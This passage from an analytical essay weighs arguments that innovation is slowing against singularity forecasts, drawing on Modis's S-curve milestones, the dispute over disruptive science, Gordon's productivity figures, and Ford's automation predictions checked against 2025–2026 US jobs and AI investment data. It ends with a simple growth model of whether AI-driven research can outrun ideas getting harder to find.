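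The rise in patents doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive. Courts began to allow more software patents, and companies now collect patents as protection against each other's lawsuits. A patent count also gives a new bottle cap the same weight as the transistor. Patent counts are therefore weak evidence for or against Huebner's argument, whether they are falling, as they once were, or rising.

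### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil used, accepts that change has been speeding up but thinks it is about to slow down. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis thinks all natural growth follows an S-curve. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, because more rabbits have more young, and then stop as the grass runs out.

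Kurzweil agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but he expects the ceilings to be too high to matter before the singularity. He argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually adds up to one large S-curve, which also levels off. He estimates from the histories of oil production, computer chips and population that a trend starts to look explosive when it has reached 7–13% of its ceiling. If so, it can grow only about 7- to 14-fold from that point, which is far too little for a singularity.

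That estimate has done badly with computer chips. Modis thought the number of transistors on a processor could grow at most eightfold after 2012. A leading processor had about 3 billion that year, so the limit would be about 25 billion. Apple's M2 Ultra, which joins two chips, had 134 billion in 2023. Modis also expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans and 67% of people in the European Union, but by 2023 more than nine in ten were online in both places. He expected the American economy to grow more and more slowly from 2013, but it grew faster over the next decade than it had from 2000 until then.

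The method has also had successes. Modis fitted a curve to figures up to 1988 and correctly predicted that AIDS deaths would level off in the mid-1990s at a little over 2% of all American deaths, when many people feared far worse. But his failed forecasts all erred in the same direction, putting the ceiling too low or the slowdown too early, and they were about technology and the economy, the subjects relevant here.

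For his argument about progress as a whole, Modis combined events from several timelines into 28 major milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. The change each one brings is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. The gap was 123 years after the industrial revolution and 45 years after the transistor and DNA, so by this measure the transistor and DNA brought almost three times as much change.

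An S-curve and an exponential fitted these data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | If change follows an S-curve | If change is exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In 2021, for a symposium in Prague, Modis checked the forecasts. Five milestones should have occurred by then according to the exponential curve, but he could not find one comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy (Modis, 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*).

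This fairly refutes the exponential column, but Kurzweil never made that column's forecast. The gaps between its milestones roughly halve each time, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2022, whereas Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on the price of computing.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted. Modis cut the list down to 14 milestones in human history, added suggestions from ChatGPT and fitted a new curve, which puts the next milestone at about 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) keeps that date and places AI at the top of the curve, with a decline to follow.

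The milestones show no decline in innovation. No gap in the new list is longer than the one before it, and the last four are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. As Modis says, the gaps have been shrinking less steadily, but the downward half of his curve is entirely extrapolated. If the next milestone came in 2035, the gap after AI would be only 12 years, and acceleration would resume.

Modis also has a reason from physics for expecting a decline. A cup of coffee with cream on top is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complicated. He suggests that the complexity of human society will rise and fall in the same way. The comparison doesn't show when that would happen. It is also loose, because a cup of coffee left alone ends up fully mixed, while the Earth constantly receives new energy from the sun.

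### The trouble with lists of milestones

Kurzweil's chart and Modis's curve use some of the same data, so they share its faults. Modis acknowledges many of them. One of his timelines came without dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

The results depend on who makes the list and when. In the 2012 version, *Homo sapiens* appears before people tamed fire, and agriculture begins about 19,000 years ago. In the 2026 version, fire comes first, and agriculture begins about 10,000 years ago. Modis's 2021 count has the same weakness. He found no milestones where someone who counted smartphones or gene editing would have found at least one.

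People also forget older events, which distorts the lists and would by itself make milestones cluster near the present, whatever century a list was made in. Modis raises this possibility himself. In 2012 he wrote that someone had told him Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. His 2026 list includes social media in its latest milestone.

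He replies that the shape of his curve depends almost entirely on the milestones since the Renaissance, and that nobody is likely to have forgotten a major one from so short a period. This is reasonable, but people can overrate what they have just lived through. His reply also means that a curve with three adjustable constants depends mainly on five gaps between milestones.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reaches Modis's conclusion from a different curve. It fits similar milestones with a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2027, much like von Foerster's formula for population, and treats that date as the point where the acceleration ends. This is a sensible way to read a formula that goes to infinity, but it doesn't show how far technology will advance afterwards.

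### Why early data can't show where the ceiling is

Suppose a technology doubles every year and nobody knows whether it has a ceiling. The table compares an exponential curve with two S-curves that begin almost identically.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
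| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 99 |

After two years the three curves are within 4% of each other, so a measurement error of 5% would hide the difference. After four years, a careful observer could detect the ceiling of 100 but not yet the ceiling of 1,000. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 1% when the S-curve is at a hundredth of its ceiling, 11% at a tenth, 33% at a quarter and 100% at half.

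Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that some S-shaped curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even perfect measurements of the first half of such a curve would reveal nothing about when growth will slow. They explain that early data mostly tell us the growth rate, with almost no information about what will eventually limit growth.

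Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point too close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since announced that the peak was near, but production went on rising. A July 2020 study used a similar curve to predict a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, but there had been at least ten times as many within little more than a year. Modis's forecasts fit this pattern, because he has placed the world at or near the top of its curve in every version since 2002.

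Sandberg and colleagues' point also counts against Kurzweil. If early data can't show where the ceiling is, they can't show that it is far away either. Finding out requires studying what limits the growth, such as the size of atoms for transistors or the supply of grass for rabbits.

### Gordon's slower economy

The economist Robert Gordon has better evidence of a slowdown because he measures output per hour of work instead of relying on anybody's list. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he found that American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate and in 43 at the later one.

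Some of that growth comes from better-educated workers and from more machines and buildings. The rest comes from total factor productivity, which economists often use as a rough measure of innovation. It grew by about 1.9% a year before 1970 and by 0.6% afterwards. Its growth recovered to 1.0% between 1994 and 2004, when businesses adopted the internet, but then fell to 0.4%.

Gordon's explanation is that the great inventions between 1870 and 1970 changed nearly everything about daily life, and that many of those changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and has not become faster since. Homes got running water, electric light and central heating for the first time. He asks readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and most people choose to keep the water and toilets.

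Economists who have looked for an increase in the error in output figures have mostly found too little to explain the slowdown. People often object that the figures miss much of what computers provide, because search engines and video calls are free to users. But the figures also missed a great deal before 1970, such as the full value of a child surviving an infection thanks to antibiotics, so the error would have to have become much larger to account for the slowdown.

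The slowdown in the United States was real, but it doesn't fit the pattern Huebner and Modis describe. Growth of 1.6% a year is still exponential. In an economy near a ceiling, productivity growth would head towards zero, and American productivity growth did not. Gordon expected output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. In American businesses it grew by nearly 2% a year between late 2019 and 2024, although business productivity usually grows a little faster than that of the whole economy. Five years are too few to prove him wrong, since the revival of the 1990s lasted ten years and then faded.

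### The dispute over disruptive science

The largest body of data supporting the claim that innovation is slowing comes from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published in Nature in January 2023. They examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents to see whether new work replaces older work or builds on it.

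Their measure, the CD index, looks at who cites a paper in the five years after it appears. Later papers fall into three groups: F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and its references, and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the later papers all cite the new paper without its references, and −1 means that they all cite both. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. But a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which helped win Kohn a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

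The average score for papers fell by 92–100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. In the physical sciences, it fell from 0.36 to about zero. The average score for patents fell by 79–92% between 1980 and 2010.

If a paper has no references, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives it a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left these off the graphs, but they still counted towards the averages. The researchers then checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had references that the databases had failed to record. References were missing more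 often from the records of older work, so the past looked more disruptive than it was. When the researchers removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

The 972,000 papers make up 4.3% of the papers with a score. Each has a score of 1, so together they add 0.043 to the average. The average is only 0.040, so these papers account for all of it, and even a modest fall in their share would look like a collapse in disruptive science.

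Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains after the correction. When they left out every paper without references and used the critics' preferred database, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the entries they could check in that database were not research, and that the entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Then they ran the critics' statistical model on the original data and found that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 0.082, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

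They are right that a fall of 0.082 is more than nothing, but it is less than a quarter of the fall they first reported for the physical sciences. They also stress that the result is statistically significant, but with more than 20 million papers almost any difference would be.

Another fault, identified in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023), is that the patent data leave out references to patents from before 1976. Patents from 1980 therefore seem to build on almost nothing, which accounts for 88% of the reported fall in disruptiveness. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) criticises the measure itself. Scientists now publish more papers with longer reference lists, so a later paper is more likely to cite, by chance, something that a new paper also cites. This lowers the new paper's score even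 if science hasn't changed. Petersen and colleagues' corrected figures suggest that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026).

Nature published the critique by Holst and colleagues on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from Park and colleagues. The critics had softened their title and now wrote that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the correction shows the 2023 result is not a reliable basis for saying that science has become less groundbreaking, but doesn't show that it has become more so. Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the decline "holds every time" and that the interesting question now is why it happens. He and his co-authors count more than 100 other studies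 that found a decline, some of which don't use citations.

The average disruptiveness of papers and patents has probably fallen somewhat, but nobody has shown a collapse. Park, Leahey and Funk found in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed about the same while the number of ordinary ones grew enormously, so even the original result didn't mean that there were fewer breakthroughs. Huebner's figure for inventions per person fell for a similar reason, since the number of inventions held up while the population grew.

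### Whether a general slowdown applies to AI

The average rate of progress across all technology is little guide to progress in any one field. Computers improved fastest during the decades Gordon describes as slow. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while productivity growth across the economy fell by almost half. Park and colleagues mention studies that found research becoming *more* disruptive in young fields such as AI, and Modis expects AI to bring more change than the internet did. Someone could accept every slowdown these writers describe and still expect AI to improve very quickly.

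The same history is a bigger problem for people who expect a singularity across all of science and technology, as Kurzweil and Jack Clark do. A million-fold improvement in computer chips did not speed up the rest of the economy for long, nor did it make aeroplanes faster or houses much cheaper to build. AI could likewise transform software and mathematics, where it has already solved famous problems, while slow experiments and construction work still limit progress in other fields. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need those other fields to speed up, at least at first, because it begins with AI research alone.

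What a slowdown implies for AI also depends on its cause. If people have already made the easiest discoveries, machines will face the harder ones too, and will have to be much better researchers than people just to keep up the old pace. But Huebner suggests that innovation may be reaching the limits of the human brain, and he lists artificial intelligence among the inventions that could reverse the decline. Modis suspects that change is slowing because population growth is. Population growth peaked about 25 years before his peak in complexity, which is roughly the time it takes a newborn to grow up and start contributing. If a shortage of able people is holding innovation back, machines that can do research would remove the cause of the slowdown, and a company can copy a trained model much faster than a person can grow up.

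## What jobs, spending and AI investment show so far

Ford's book, published in 2009, ends with a list of signs to watch for over the next 10 to 20 years, a period that runs until 2029. The list includes investment in labour-saving technology, new industries that create few jobs, poor prospects for graduates, long-term unemployment at every level of education, and weak consumer spending. American figures for 2025 and 2026 match some of these signs well and others not at all.

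### What would count for or against Ford

Investment in AI is not a useful sign that Ford is right, because it would probably be significant even if he were wrong. He expected weak consumer spending to push investors towards robotics and AI, but added in a footnote that these fields would probably attract significant investment in a strong recovery too.

In the technology paradox, mass job losses cut consumer spending, which reduces investment in better machines. The best test is therefore whether AI investment rises and falls with consumer spending.

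| Consumer spending | AI investment | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Falls because machines have taken people's jobs | Falls too | Strong support for Ford |
| Falls because machines have taken people's jobs | Keeps rising | Ford is wrong about the incentive, as the layoff-trap model suggests |
| Holds up although workers get a smaller share of income | Keeps rising | Evidence against Ford, because other buyers have replaced workers |
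| Holds up | Falls | No test of Ford, because something else put investors off |

### Office jobs and young workers

Two of Ford's guesses look right so far. He thought automation might reach office workers first, because software costs less to install than machinery, and he expected entry-level jobs to suffer most.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

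The number of "missing" jobs depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extends the faster growth of 2015–2019, 1.9% a year, and gets a shortfall twice as large. For industries with 30 million workers in total, assuming growth half a percentage point faster adds more than a million missing jobs over seven years. The fall of 700,000 is firmer because it compares two actual figures.

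According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the main white-collar sectors kept increasing their output over three years while their employment shrank, so a lack of customers does not explain the job losses. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would companies that had hired too many people and were now managing with fewer.

Payroll records can separate the two explanations a little better. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts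 for anything that affected a whole company at once, such as falling sales, so general cost-cutting alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison could still be misleading if companies that had overhired cut back most on junior programmers.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reviews the research up to June 2026. It concludes that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but that its effects on the labour market as a whole look small and mixed. The economists think most of the change is still to come.

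Graduates are having a hard time, as Ford expected. UA.News' *42% of recent US graduates work in jobs not requiring a degree* gives Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for recent graduates aged 22 to 27. In June 2026 their unemployment rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers. Between 1990 and 2018, recent graduates had the higher rate in only eight months. Computer science was once the safe choice, but its graduates had an unemployment rate of 7% in 2024, compared with 2.1% for nursing graduates. But the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree was 42%, slightly lower than in late 2025 and below its pandemic peak.

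### Other reasons for weak hiring

AI may have worsened the fall in white-collar employment and the relatively high unemployment among recent graduates, but it can't have started either trend. Employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. Recent graduates have had higher unemployment than other workers in every month since January 2021, almost two years before that release.

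The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention two other causes, higher interest rates and the end of the hiring spree that followed the pandemic. Both hit technology companies hard. Levanon also blames a long-term oversupply of graduates, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. If universities produce graduates faster than the economy creates graduate jobs, some will struggle to find one regardless of what machines can do.

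Hiring across the economy has been weak for reasons that have little to do with technology. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, when uncertainty about tariffs discouraged hiring. They added an average of 86,000 a month in 2026 through October, before the latest revisions. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000.

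A loss of 6,000 jobs would once have suggested a recession, but the country now needs far fewer new jobs to keep people in work. Baby boomers are retiring and the government has cut immigration, so fewer people are looking for work. Some economists think unemployment could stay level with almost no new jobs at all. In February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero in 2025 (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*).

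The unemployment rate helps distinguish a shortage of jobs from a shortage of workers. If machines were destroying jobs faster than people could find new ones, unemployment should rise, but it fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026. A shrinking supply of workers therefore better explains weak hiring overall, though it doesn't explain why office jobs declined while other jobs grew.

### Unemployment and output per hour

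Ford's most important sign was a new kind of lasting unemployment that would spread from school dropouts to well-paid professionals. There is little trace of it. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that 1.9 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. That is about 1.1% of the labour force.

These people make up 28% of the unemployed, but that share can rise simply because fewer people are newly out of work. Total unemployment fell by about 900,000 over the year, and roughly two-thirds of the fall was among people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, likewise warns that the typical length of unemployment is misleading.

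The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, but this doesn't seem to be hiding job losses. Berger reports that 80.7% of people of prime working age had a job in November, the same as a month earlier, and ConsumerAffairs reports a fall in the number of people who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them.

The trouble also hasn't spread to every level of education. Americans without degrees were having one of their best job markets in years, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report listed on the Burning Glass Institute's press page, *In the news*. Ford instead expected unskilled workers to suffer even more than usual.

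Output per hour also helps show how much work machines have taken over. Suppose they took over a fifth of all working hours in five years, about the lowest share Ford had in mind, and the economy produced as much as before. People would then produce the same amount in 80% of the time, so output per hour would rise by 25%, or 4.6% a year, even if nothing else improved. It actually rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

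US labour productivity growth has picked up, though, averaging 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the twelve years before, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Carollo and colleagues think that most of the improvement began before companies had generative AI, and that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) similarly describe AI use as widespread but shallow, with benefits that have come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs.

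### New industries with few workers

The evidence better supports Ford's expectation that new industries will employ few people. Google's owner, Alphabet, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. AI may be spreading this pattern to small companies. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms had stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes this to AI agents doing work that a founder would once have hired someone to do.

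The AI industry has created many jobs indirectly. American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 but added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and construction firms went from a small loss to a gain of 95,000. Economists at the consultancy EY-Parthenon attribute the gains partly to data centres and the power plants that serve them. Ford anticipated this kind of exception too. He wrote that installing solar panels and wind turbines would create work only once, because the jobs end when the equipment is in place. Jobs building a data centre also end when it is finished.

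### Pay, profits and spending

Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Workers will probably receive less than half of income for 2026 as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929. Company profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

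A separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 53.0%, the lowest since 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) points out that it was 63.9% in early 2000, so the decline began long before today's AI. Economists also blame cheap imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Some of the fall isn't real, because the official figures count the pay of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could already be adding to the decline without destroying any jobs. If AI takes over the best-paid tasks, a computer science graduate may still find work, but at a lower salary.

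Workers' income can rise even as their share of output falls. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Ford's argument works only if workers' total spending power falls.

Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) reproduces official figures showing that consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, the opposite of what Ford expected. Consumer spending contributed 2.8 percentage points of the economy's 4.3% growth.

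Wages can't easily explain spending that grows this fast. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that richer Americans who own AI shares have driven the increase. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has almost doubled in three years. Edwards' *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (2026) reports that in February, analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed a third of American growth to AI investment and extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen.

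This looks like a fragile version of Hanson's answer to Ford, in which owners buy what workers no longer can. It is fragile because shareholders' spending is based partly on profits that AI companies have yet to earn. Some consumer demand currently depends on AI investment, the reverse of the dependence Ford described. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce both consumer demand and AI investment, even if no workers lost their jobs to machines.

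### How companies are paying for AI

AI investment has grown sharply while labour's share of income has been falling. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects them to spend over $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed all the cash their ordinary business brings in.

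Current revenue therefore still pays for most of the boom, but no longer all of it. The companies have begun to borrow and to rent data centres owned by other investors, often with money from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements hide some of the debt. A company's accounts can look healthy while the separate firm that owns its data centre has large debts.

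Lenders have already become more nervous. *Despite Turmoil in AI Bonds & Stocks, Near-Exponential AI Spending Growth Continues* (Richter, 2026) describes months of falling prices for AI companies' bonds, which make new borrowing more expensive. Yet spending on data-centre construction in October was 94% higher than a year earlier. Thirteen big AI companies together hold more than $1.1 trillion in cash, so they could keep building for some time even if borrowing became harder.

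The reason for this spending is expected profit. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify this level of investment, which he considers very unlikely.

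The $2 trillion in revenue that investors hope for could create Ford's problem or avoid it, depending on where it comes from. If it came entirely from replacing workers, and businesses paid AI companies half of each wage they saved, workers would lose $4 trillion in wages. That is about a quarter of what American workers now earn, although the loss would be spread more widely because AI companies sell to the whole world. If the revenue came from new products instead, nobody would have to lose a wage. Present spending doesn't show which source the revenue would come from.

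### Whether the boom is hiding a slump

Someone who agrees with Ford could argue that demand is already weak and that AI spending is hiding the weakness. Ford thought consumer borrowing might have hidden the effects of automation before 2008.

Some well-known figures seem to support this. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Van Nieuwerburgh goes further in a Columbia Business School article, saying the country would "basically be in a recession right now" without them.

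Furman (2026) later made a more careful calculation in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Investment in data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year. The part above its earlier trend comes to 1.3% of US output, but about one percentage point of that is imported equipment, which adds nothing to American production. This leaves about 0.3%, which is also the model's estimate of how much the buildout has raised output. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

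The simple subtraction from 2025 gives a more dramatic answer because it removes the data centres and leaves everything else unchanged. But the boom has pushed up interest rates, which holds back house building and other investment. Without the boom, some of that investment would have gone ahead.

Furman estimates that without the combined effect of the buildout and the stock market, the unemployment rate would now be roughly 4.3% instead of 4.0%. That is still low, so a hidden slump is unlikely, though he notes that the estimate is only as good as the model. He also finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. This fits Ford better, since he expected businesses to hold back on everything except labour-saving technology. But he thought they would do so because consumers had stopped spending,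 which hasn't happened.

### Why a few years can't settle it

The figures fit the third row of the table best. Labour's share of income has fallen to a record low, consumers are still spending, and AI investment has roughly doubled in a year. This counts against the idea that AI investment depends on workers keeping their share of income.

The record so far is weak evidence about Ford's main claim, because the mass job loss he describes hasn't happened, and an economy can absorb a small loss of jobs but fail to absorb a much larger one. His assumptions imply permanent job losses for between a fifth and a third of workers, which in today's United States would be more than 30 million people. Even Levanon's estimate of 3 million missing office jobs is less than a tenth of that, and many of the people who might have filled them are working elsewhere.

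Ford anticipated this difficulty. He said his predictions could fail either because the economy can provide work for nearly everyone however good machines become, or because he was early, which he thought more likely. This makes his general theory hard to refute, but we can check his timing. In 2009 he guessed that the economy was already close to the point where automation would make sustained growth difficult. Seventeen years later, unemployment is 4% and the economy is growing quickly, so he was wrong at least about the timing.

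An ordinary recession would test Ford's argument better than more years of growth, because consumer spending would fall and economists could see how companies changed their AI budgets. If companies cut AI spending as sharply as their other investment, Ford's argument would look much stronger. If they protected their AI budgets, or raised them to save on wages, it would be hard to believe that a larger slump would stop the development of AI.

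## Whether AI research can outrun the rising cost of new ideas

Even if companies keep paying for AI, each improvement may cost more than the last. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection to Kurzweil in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They called the effect the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as people study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated.

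Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They expected the scientific route to take until well after 2045 unless science sped up enormously.

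In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued mainly that the brain's design can't be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, which he thought would compress to about 50 million bytes. He also gave an example of software improving faster than hardware. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster.

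The genome argument is weaker than it looks, since short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The dispute about the brain mattered less than either side expected, because today's AI owes little to brain science. The complexity brake remains relevant only as the general claim that each discovery makes the next one harder. That claim is also Thorstad's main reason for doubting a singularity, and economists have measured the effect.

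### Chips and corn

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the amount of research going into it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years. Research on corn seed grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, with no lasting rise in how fast yields grew. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

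Progress continued in both fields because research effort kept growing, but the extra effort achieved far more in chips than in corn. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times while research on chips doubled about four times, or about five doublings for each doubling of effort. Research on corn seed doubled four and a half times, but yields didn't quite double once, so each doubling of effort came with about a fifth of a doubling in yields.

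This difference is crucial for an intelligence explosion, because machines that do AI research could easily outrun its rising difficulty if the field is like chip research, but not if it is like corn research.

### A model of the loop

Economists usually describe research with an equation based on a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = k × E^a × A^(1−b)

E is research effort, A is the existing level of technology, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. Economists usually assume it is no higher than 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces about 52% more ideas per year. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same team achieves half the percentage growth it did before.

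When people do the research, growth fades for any b above zero unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* that in models of this kind, spending a larger share of income on research raises the level of technology, but long-run growth depends on population growth.

AI could change this because better AI also means more research effort. Let A now stand for efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do. If AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed, doubling A doubles the AI workforce. E then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

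new ideas per year = k × A^(1+a−b)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(a−b). As A rises, this rate increases if a is greater than b, but falls toward zero if a is less than b, even though machines do all the work.

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(−0.1) times as long as the last, or about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.6 months and the one after that 5.2. All the doublings together take about 7.5 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the model, as in any case of hyperbolic growth. If we swap the two values, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

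| Improvement in efficiency | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| About 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 20.9 years |
| About 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 6.5 years | 15 years | 48.8 years |

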